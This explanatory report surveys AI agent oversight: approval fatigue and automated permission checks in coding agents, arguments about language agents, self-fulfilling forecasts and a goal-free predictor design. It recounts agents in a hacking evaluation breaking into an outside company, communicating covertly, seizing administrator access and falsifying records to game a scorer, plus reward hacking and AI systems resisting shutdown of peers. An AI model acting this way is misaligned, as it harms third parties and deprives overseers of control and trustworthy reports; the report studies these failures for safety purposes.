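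Users who interrupt an agent also act later than users who approve each action, and may be too late to stop a bad email from going out. This matters little for most of what agents do, because only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, but watching is a poor substitute for approval in those cases, which number about 8,000 in the sample.

Growing trust may explain only part of the rise in automatic approval. New users start with manual approval, and some take a while to find the setting that changes it. The figures also cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give agents more autonomy from the start.

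The sample of tool calls shows a similar pattern in other companies' software. A person took part in some way in 73% of all calls, but the share was 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so people supervise complex tasks less closely even though such tasks leave more room for mistakes.

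Complex tasks aren't always dangerous, though. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine monitoring of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, but hiding code inside ordinary software to steal access keys scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests, but it couldn't tell tests from real use.

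The model initiates some of the remaining human involvement. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In about 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. This safeguard works even when the user isn't paying attention, but it depends on the model recognising its own uncertainty, and a developer who wanted fewer interruptions could train the model not to ask.

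Anthropic sells the product it studied and has an interest in presenting automatic approval as mature supervision. It also uses the findings to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. Jellyfish's data can't establish whether users are still supervising their agents. Human involvement was low in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones, but "low" means that the user was active for 30% of the time or less. Someone who silently watched an agent for an hour would seem to fall into that category.

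### Approval fatigue

People asked to approve a long series of mostly harmless actions tend to stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they evidently read plans. A plan also comes once, at a natural pause, whereas permission requests can arrive dozens of times a day while the user is busy with something else.

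Anthropic directly tested attention to permission requests with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

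The testers had no work of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than programmers at their own companies, but people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were equally low throughout. At such catch rates, an approval step is rarely worthwhile under the break-even rule, which in the earlier example assumed a reviewer who caught 60% of errors.

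A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. Asking for approval more often can therefore reduce oversight if it annoys users into turning the checks off.

### An automated check instead of a person

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in Claude Code in March 2026. Before a potentially harmful action takes effect, a separate model checks whether it is destructive or goes beyond what the user asked for. Harmless actions go ahead. If an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

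Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Users can still approve each action, but they now have to opt in to doing so. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that auto mode runs nine times as long between interruptions as the previous default did.

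In March, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which Claude was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic described the result as a clear improvement on having no checks but arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It said that auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

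In the August experiment, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and the testers missed 86%. Anthropic's figures are enough to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Tester approved the command | Tester refused the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 800 | 137 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 110 | 6 |

If auto mode and a tired person had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so the tired person would have added only 0.6 percentage points. A careful person might have added much more.

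Better checking may not reduce accidents if people respond by giving agents more to do. At these rates, auto mode would let through as many dangerous commands as the testers did if agents attempted about eight times as many of them. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action without an explicit request in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

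When auto mode appeared, the programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on AI tools, objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that an AI-based check won't always give the same answer. He said he would rather have a sandbox, which restricts an agent's access to files and networks by fixed rules. By August he agreed that the check was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in his own post on the new default, also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that still got through and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He planned to keep working on ways to run agents without access to anything they could use to do harm.

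Willison's approach limits the tools and access an agent has, whereas auto mode limits how the agent uses them. A sandbox works even if the agent and the automated check make the same mistake. But an agent that can't reach the company's servers can't repair them, and Anthropic reports that users have to reconfigure a sandbox for each new ability. Users who find that tedious have the same reason to loosen a sandbox as they had to switch off approvals.

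### What people still decide

Even users who don't approve an agent's individual actions usually choose its goal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the important decisions in each session and classified them as planning, such as what to build and what counts as finished, or execution, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

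Claude took about ten actions per user request on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about eight when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. So users who let the agent decide what to do also tend to let it work longer without intervening.

People who knew more about the task gave Claude more autonomy. Claude took about 12 actions per request in sessions with experts and five in sessions with novices. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert at specifying accounting software. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions with novices, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users at intermediate level or above. This fits the more favourable account of automatic approval, in which people give an agent more autonomy when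 they can judge its work.

However, the work shifted toward systems in live use. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19% over the seven months, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in a running service may reach customers before a test catches it, which is less of a risk with a draft program.

The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person types requests. Anthropic says a substantial share of activity happens without a person at the keyboard, and it has not yet measured who makes which decisions in those sessions. The study leaves out agents that start on a nightly schedule, for example, so the 70% figure probably overstates how much people decide across all use of Claude Code.

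### Beyond coding tools

Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting tool calls exaggerates software's lead, because coding takes many small steps while booking a table takes few. But trust may also grow more slowly in fields with no equivalent of software tests. A lawyer, for example, may have to repeat much of an agent's research to check it.

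Surveys suggest that large firms are nonetheless adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their company was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling meant that the company had moved beyond trials in at least one part of the business. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

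Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, compared with 39% in the previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). This is weak evidence about agents in particular, because the question covers all AI and a company may not be able to trace a small saving through its accounts. Still, it suggests that firms are expanding their use of agents before they can see the benefit in their overall results, perhaps because they expect it later or fear falling behind. Cost also discourages autonomy. About 20% of respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI, and an agent that works for hours costs more than a chatbot that answers one question.

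The survey also can't show how much freedom these agents have. McKinsey defined them as systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, but a company could run thousands of such agents and still have a person approve everything they do.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2026 that agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected.

OpenAI's researchers probably use agents as heavily as anyone, and they still intervene often. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote. By mid-August, however, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who only watched agents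 could spend about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work.

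## How a model's conduct changes when it is allowed to act

Bad advice from a language model in a chat window does no damage unless someone follows it. In an agent loop, the same text takes effect immediately, and many users no longer approve each step. The harm then depends on what the model tends to do when nobody checks its next action. A model that learned from human writing might behave as decently in a loop as in a chat, since it is still only generating text. Or the chance to act, and the training that makes a model good at acting, might lead to conduct that never appears in a chat.

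### The case for language agents

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, makes the most detailed case for the hopeful answer. They define a language agent as a language model inside a scaffold that stores its beliefs, goals, plans and observations as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers filled with such agents in 2023. Each agent started with a written backstory. The scaffold recorded what the agent saw, and the model picked out the important memories and used them to write a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him. Anyone could find out why by reading his goal and his plan.

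Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare these agents with systems that acquire their goals through reinforcement learning, and they think language agents largely avoid three problems.

A reward can fail to capture what its designer wanted. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent doesn't need a reward function to specify its goal, because the user can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and the model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

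Even with a good reward, a system may learn to pursue something that only accompanied success in training. In one experiment, agents learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved them to a world with many keys and few chests, they kept collecting keys for their own sake. A language agent that knows what keys are for should stop once it has enough to open the chests.

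The third problem is that nobody can easily tell why a neural network does what it does. The network inside a language agent is just as opaque, but the agent's goal and plan are in English, so a person or a weaker AI can read the plan and stop the agent before it acts.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then estimate how much this matters. They start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimates of the chance that people lose control of an AGI, with catastrophic results. Each row below is conditional on the rows above it.

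| Step towards catastrophe | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

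The last two columns are illustrative, and the reductions are based on judgement, not measurement. The third row depends on people catching dangerous agents by reading their plans. If reading the plans didn't help, the 0.05% would become 0.5%.

They also consider whether a very advanced model might develop its own goals and slip them into the plans it writes. They think this unlikely, because nobody tells the model that its answers are controlling an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs. If it stored a long-term scheme in the agent's memory, people could read it there. As a further precaution, developers could keep the model at GPT-4's level of reasoning and improve only its memory and affordances, or have a model like GPT-4 grade each plan for danger. They accept that building no agents may be even safer, though they worry that an oracle might develop goals unexpectedly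 as it improves.

Seth Herd saw a similar advantage when Auto-GPT appeared. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* he wrote that such agents take goals and reason about them in English, which makes them very easy to interpret. But he listed several ways the approach could fail. People may write a bad goal, and he was appalled that someone had suggested "reducing suffering", presumably because an agent could achieve that by leaving nobody alive to suffer. The agent may misread its goal or lose it among the subgoals it creates, and any further learning may shift its behaviour. He later thought the biggest advantage of these agents was that developers train language models to follow instructions as people intend them. The agent's good conduct then depends on the model's training as well as on how its goal is worded.

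### Where the argument is weak

A goal that everyone can read can still be harmful. In April 2023, a user told ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT, to destroy humanity. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, it planned to find the most destructive weapons available, ran a few Google searches, settled on the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear weapon, and tweeted about it. It lacked the intelligence and the means to do more. Its goal and plan were readable, but the person best placed to read them was the user who had written the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude deliberate misuse from their estimate, so ChaosGPT doesn't refute them, but it does show that being able to read an agent's goal helps prevent harm only when the operator wants to prevent it.

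A more serious difficulty is that developers no longer build agents the way the argument assumes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommended investing in language agents instead of reinforcement learning agents. Companies have since combined the two by training language models with rewards on long tasks. The user still writes the goal in English, but the model's habits now come partly from whatever behavior was rewarded in training. If a program rewards the model each time a test passes, the model may learn to make tests pass by any available means, even though the written goal is still "fix the bug". The Lego problem is then in the model's learned habits, which nobody can read, rather than in the written goal.

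Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted part of this. They expected language agents to struggle with tasks that need practice or experiment, which would give developers a reason to spend more on reinforcement learning. They suggested confining this training to separate modules for narrow skills. They also cite a robot that learned from human ratings to hold its arm between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

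Reviewers may also learn little about an agent's steps from reading its plan. "Find the file this task needs" looks harmless, but whether it leads to harm depends on where the agent looks when the file isn't in the expected place. An agent may take hundreds of steps, each a small extension of the one before, and a reviewer who sees them one at a time may never see one that seems to be the point to stop the agent.

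### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents with ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products, and without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that its customers' agents have. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

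Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the episode didn't affect its products or customer data.

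Unlike ChaosGPT, the agents had not been given a harmful goal. They were instructed to attack a particular test program through one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. But many of the tasks had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

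The agents responded to impossible tasks by looking for ways to cheat. They worked out the answers within hours but expected the scorer to check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the answers they already had would have passed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents' break-in at a company was more serious than ChaosGPT's tweet, even though they were trying to pass a test and ChaosGPT had a monstrous goal.

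This is strong evidence that a clear instruction in plain English is not enough to keep an agent within bounds. The agents understood the restriction, discussed it at length and worked hard to get round it. They also wrote about their tools, their remaining budgets and the program that would score them, which undermines the premise that a model won't know it is driving an agent.

### What the agents' written reasoning revealed

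The incident gives more support to the claim that people can see what language agents are doing. Many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get a solution. Another stopped because it thought it shouldn't damage real systems, then resumed when another agent messaged it to go ahead. A few refused and left. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

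OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning and raises an alarm, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because it's easier to catch a kind of misconduct that has been seen before. Even so, it supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that readable reasoning makes dangerous agents easier to stop, if someone or something reads it in time.

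The amount of text is a serious obstacle for human readers. Most of the agents' transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read them. Wijk and colleagues had around 1,300 transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice.

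Agents also falsified the record of some of their actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, because their target was the automatic scorer. But a falsified record also misleads human readers, whatever the agent's motive.

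Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to one of the test runs, and the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. It closed that route and resumed testing two days later. The leaders handling the July alert didn't know how significant the message board was. Each sign had seemed to call for a small repair, and OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

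### Incidents in other tests

Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The misconfiguration let the models reach real organisations, but the models still carried out the attacks. Mistaking a real company for part of an exercise is different from deciding to break a rule the agent understands, as many of OpenAI's agents did. The remedies also differ, because a correct set-up would have prevented these breaches, whereas OpenAI's agents got past barriers that OpenAI had deliberately put in place.

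The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 test runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. An unsanctioned action isn't necessarily harmful, so this isn't a rate of break-ins. The affected runs averaged nearly two such actions each, which suggests that an agent that takes one is fairly likely to take another.

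These figures can't be applied to everyday work. The tests concerned hacking, so the models had reason to look for weaknesses, and some of OpenAI's agents could reason for far longer than its products allow. An agent reconciling invoices isn't asked to hack anything. But Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards, so the behaviour doesn't seem limited to one OpenAI model.

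### Half a million lines in eleven days

An agent's persistence can also be very useful. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. By his account, AI agents supervised by one engineer took 11 days to port 535,496 lines of Bun's code, that is, to rewrite it for a new language or system while preserving what it does.

That is about 48,700 lines a day. An engineer reading for eight hours a day would have had 0.6 seconds for each line, so the supervisors can't have approved the code line by line. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful code review, reading it all would have taken about 1,340 hours, or 167 working days. With a tool that wrote the same code equally fast but waited for someone to approve every line, the 11-day job would have taken eight months.

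Porting suits agents unusually well, because the old version shows what the new one should do and a program can compare the two. Agents designing a new product would have no old version to check against. The account is also Sumner's own, and he has an interest in the reputation of coding agents, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. His account doesn't establish how long a team of people would have taken, and some faults in half a million lines may take months to appear. But even if repairs later took twice as long as the port, the whole job would have taken 33 days, a fifth of the time needed just to read the code.

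OpenAI says persistence is crucial for complex tasks but was also a cause of the Hugging Face attack. Agents that gave up easily would not have attacked Hugging Face, but they would have been little help in porting half a million lines of code. The port was possible, whereas many of the ExploitGym tasks were not. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which might preserve most of the useful persistence. It is uncertain whether a model can tell an impossible task from a very hard one, and it will sometimes stop too soon.

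### Scaffold or training

None of these incidents could have happened if the models had only been able to return text to a reader. But the incidents don't show that a scaffold alone turns a harmless predictor into a dangerous agent, because these models were no longer plain predictors. OpenAI had trained the internal model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents.

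OpenAI's review of that training gives some reason to think it contributed to the behaviour. Over one of the training runs that produced the model, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common and serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Some of this behaviour earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. One would expect reinforcement learning with such rewards to produce a model that breaks out of its environment when a task seems impossible. But OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a similar model that never received them, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

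There is also evidence that the scaffold affects a model's conduct. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions used in the company's products. OpenAI's technical report describes the result as preliminary and attributes it to ChatGPT's scaffold in one place and to that of Codex, the company's coding agent, in another. Neither that report nor OpenAI's shorter account identifies the model. The scaffold and the instructions also changed together, so either could account for most of the drop. More importantly, the model could act in both versions, so the test doesn't measure what happens when a model that could only advise gains the ability to act.

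The two models in the attack were of similar size and took the same test, but differed in their training. The internal model accounted for about 95% of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. These shares don't show whether the internal model behaved worse, because neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report how many agents ran on each model. Per agent, the internal model was 19 times as active if it ran half of the agents, but only as active as GPT-5.6 Sol if it ran 95% of them.

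Some evidence from 2023 suggests that models can misbehave as agents without much training on long tasks. The Center for AI Safety described research in which language models playing text-based games often acted deceptively or sought power. Those models had learned mostly from text, which contains many characters who do both. But a game may invite such behaviour, and the result doesn't show that the same models would have given better advice.

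To separate the two effects, researchers would need two versions of one model, one trained only on text and simple instructions and the other also trained with rewards on long tasks. They would test each version on the same tasks, some of them impossible, under two conditions. In one, the model would recommend each step to a person, and in the other it would carry out the steps itself in a simulated network. The researchers would count the runs in which the model recommended or took a step outside its task. The percentages here are invented to show how the results might look.

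| | Only recommends steps | Carries out steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on text and simple instructions | 0.1% | 1% |
| Also trained with rewards on long tasks | 0.5% | 20% |

In this example, acting adds 0.9 percentage points for the first model, and the extra training adds 0.4 points when the model only advises. If the two effects added up, the last figure would be 1.4%. The other 18.6 points come from combining acting with the extra training, so it would make no sense to ask what share of the harm the scaffold alone caused.

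The instructions, the reasoning allowed and the number of steps would have to be the same throughout, because OpenAI found that agents which reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. Skill is harder to equalise. The first model might attempt fewer break-ins only because it doesn't know how, so the test should include opportunities for misconduct that need no skill, such as a password lying in an open file. The people receiving the advising model's recommendations would also have to follow any that were within bounds. Otherwise the model would never reach the later, more desperate stages of a task.

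If being allowed to act were enough to cause most of the misconduct, a model's good behaviour as an adviser would be poor evidence about any agent that customers build from it, and the main remedy would be to restrict the actions available to the model. If reward training caused most of it, even in models that only advise, a person who stayed in charge of every action would still get worse advice. If the harm came mostly from combining reward training with the ability to act, as in the table, an agent built from a model trained almost entirely on text could keep much of that model's good conduct, though it would probably be worse at long tasks.

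## Predictors designed to have no goals

In the cases described so far, people turned tools into agents by dropping approval steps, writing loops and rewarding models for finishing tasks. But a tool might also push its users towards an agent through its ordinary output, and a forecaster might learn to influence the events it forecasts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, founded LawZero to build a predictor that does neither.

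### Plans that use the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong considers someone who asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence they already have. He argues that for many goals, the best plan will be some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", because the tool is also one of their resources and may be the cleverest thing they own. The plan might do this less openly, by copying the tool's software into another program or setting up a routine in which people consult the tool constantly and always take its advice.

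One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop has no reason to create an agent that carries on, just as Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Another replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. Both points hold. Armstrong's title overstates his argument by using the word "want", but a tool can rank a plan first without wanting anything.

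What the tool scores determines whether it would also push that plan on its user. Suppose a warehouse manager asks how to cut costs, and the options are as follows.

| Recommendation | Saving if adopted | Chance the manager adopts it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the shelves | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |
| Let the tool place orders, described plainly | 12% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Let the tool place orders, described vaguely | 12% | 90% | 10.8% |

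A tool like Karnofsky's, which ranks plans by what they would save if adopted, puts automatic ordering first, and disguising that plan would not raise its rank. If a tool instead ranks its messages by what happens after the manager reads them, it will choose the vague description. Armstrong also allows for this, saying that a tool might conceal its plan depending on how people had programmed its preferences.

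Even the plain version adds to the pressure on users, because the tool recommends what Gwern expects firms to do anyway. The manager could forbid plans that put the tool in charge, but it's hard to write a rule that excludes a habit of constant consultation. A tool can recommend itself only if it can represent itself as something to use. A route planner can't do this, but a language model may be able to, because it was trained on a lot of text about AI agents. Another commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". That gradual route seems more likely, and it doesn't require the tool to be clever.

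### Forecasts that make themselves true

A pure predictor doesn't rank plans, so Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But publishing a forecast can change the event it predicts. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the chance of a bank run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank may fail, and readers use the estimate to decide whether to withdraw. If the newspaper publishes 40%, a few nervous depositors withdraw, and a run follows 40% of the time. If it publishes 98%, nearly everyone withdraws, and a run follows 98% of the time. Either forecast is accurate once readers have seen it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point.

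A common way to grade forecasts is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Scores are zero or negative, and zero is perfect. Language models learn to predict text by improving this same score. When a forecast can't affect the event, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting exactly what it believes. For the bank, the expected scores are

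40% forecast: 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6 ≈ −0.67

98% forecast: 0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ −0.10

A forecaster that maximises the score it receives after the event will publish 98% and cause the run, even if it has no opinion about banks, because it scores better when events are nearly certain and its forecast can make this one nearly certain. Across 100 such banks, there would be about 98 runs instead of 40.

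This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer tries two versions of the forecaster for a year, one that tends to settle on 40% and one that tends to settle on 98%. The developer keeps the version with the better record, meaning only to choose the more accurate one, and so selects the version that causes runs.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a bank run as an example too. If *p* is the published probability, the true probability becomes

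*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected logarithmic score, about −0.33, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the sound bank. A slightly dishonest forecast scores better. If the forecaster publishes 97%, a run follows about 94% of the time, and the expected score rises to −0.25. This fits the paper's general result that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In the paper's simple simulations with a different scoring rule, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

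Changing how forecasts are scored helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scores that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as the designer likes, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. They prove that no score can do this in general when there are more than two possible outcomes.

Another remedy is to change how the forecaster learns. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) studies training that corrects a forecast towards what happened but gives it no credit for having influenced what happened. In the bank example, this effect can be illustrated by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the frequency of runs that followed it. A forecaster that starts at 50% moves to 47.6%, then lower, and eventually settles at 10%. One that starts at 70% moves to 71.8% and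 eventually settles at 90%. Both final forecasts match the frequency of runs that follows them, and neither forecaster is rewarded for causing a run. But the bank's chance of survival now depends on where the forecaster started.

### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. The forecaster that causes bank runs is a simple example. The researchers think today's language models acquire implicit agency in both main stages of training. Models that imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and models that learn from people's ratings learn to produce whatever gets those people to rate them highly.

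Bengio gave an example of the first in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In some experiments, AI systems have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain by rewards, since protecting another system does nothing for the system itself, but people do protect others like them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a system trained on rewards could have learned to cooperate with copies of itself.

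The Scientist AI, which LawZero proposed in 2025 and set out formally in the 2026 paper, is meant to avoid both sources. Its core is a Predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The first change from ordinary training is that software labels nearly all the training text as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date where known. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "the Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is flat", which is true. The software reserves a second label for direct measurements, proven theorems and the results of running programs.

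The Predictor then has to explain the records. Whenever it explains why someone said X, it must also give a probability that X itself is true. Suppose hundreds of people post that a bank is insolvent. Before the posts, the chance of insolvency was 2%. Such a wave of posts would appear 90% of the time if the bank were insolvent and 10% of the time if it were sound, because rumours spread. By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, the chance of insolvency is now

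(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

If audited accounts then turn up that are 20 times as likely to come from a sound bank as from an insolvent one, the probability that the bank is insolvent drops to about 1%. A model that imitates the posts would keep writing that the bank is insolvent. The Predictor can forecast that people will keep posting this claim and still give it a 1% probability of being true.

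This depends on the Predictor learning what "X is true" means in subjects where it has seen almost nothing but claims. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn this because one fact can explain many separate records. For example, a compound's toxicity would explain laboratory reports, warning labels and news stories about it. The argument is much weaker for questions such as what a group of voters really wants, where there may be no measurements to correct a mistake that all the sources share. The paper assumes the Predictor will learn this meaning and leaves the assumption for experiments to test. It also lists what the labelling software must do but doesn't supply the software, and labelling errors could put claims into the data as facts.

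### Training that ignores consequences

The second change is consequence invariance, the property that training gives a predictor no reward for what its predictions cause. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of records. They may penalise it for forecasts that depart from what those records support, but not for what happens after someone uses a forecast. They also can't choose between versions by comparing their accuracy after release. The newspaper's developer chose that way and ended up with the forecaster that caused runs.

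The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Someone can ask how likely a run would be if the newspaper published a forecast of 98%, and the Predictor should answer 98%. The rule only stops training from favouring a Predictor because of those effects.

The paper also gives a mathematical version. Take any reshuffling *σ* of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves how likely everything was beforehand. Write *σQ* for the Predictor *Q* with its questions relabelled in the same way, and *ν*(*Q*′ | *Q*) for the probability that one step of training turns *Q* into *Q*′. Training is consequence-invariant if

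*ν*(*σQ*′ | *σQ*) = *ν*(*Q*′ | *Q*)

for every such *σ*. If a future coin toss is fair, for example, swapping heads and tails must make no difference to training. A method that favoured Predictors whose forecasts led to heads would fail this test.

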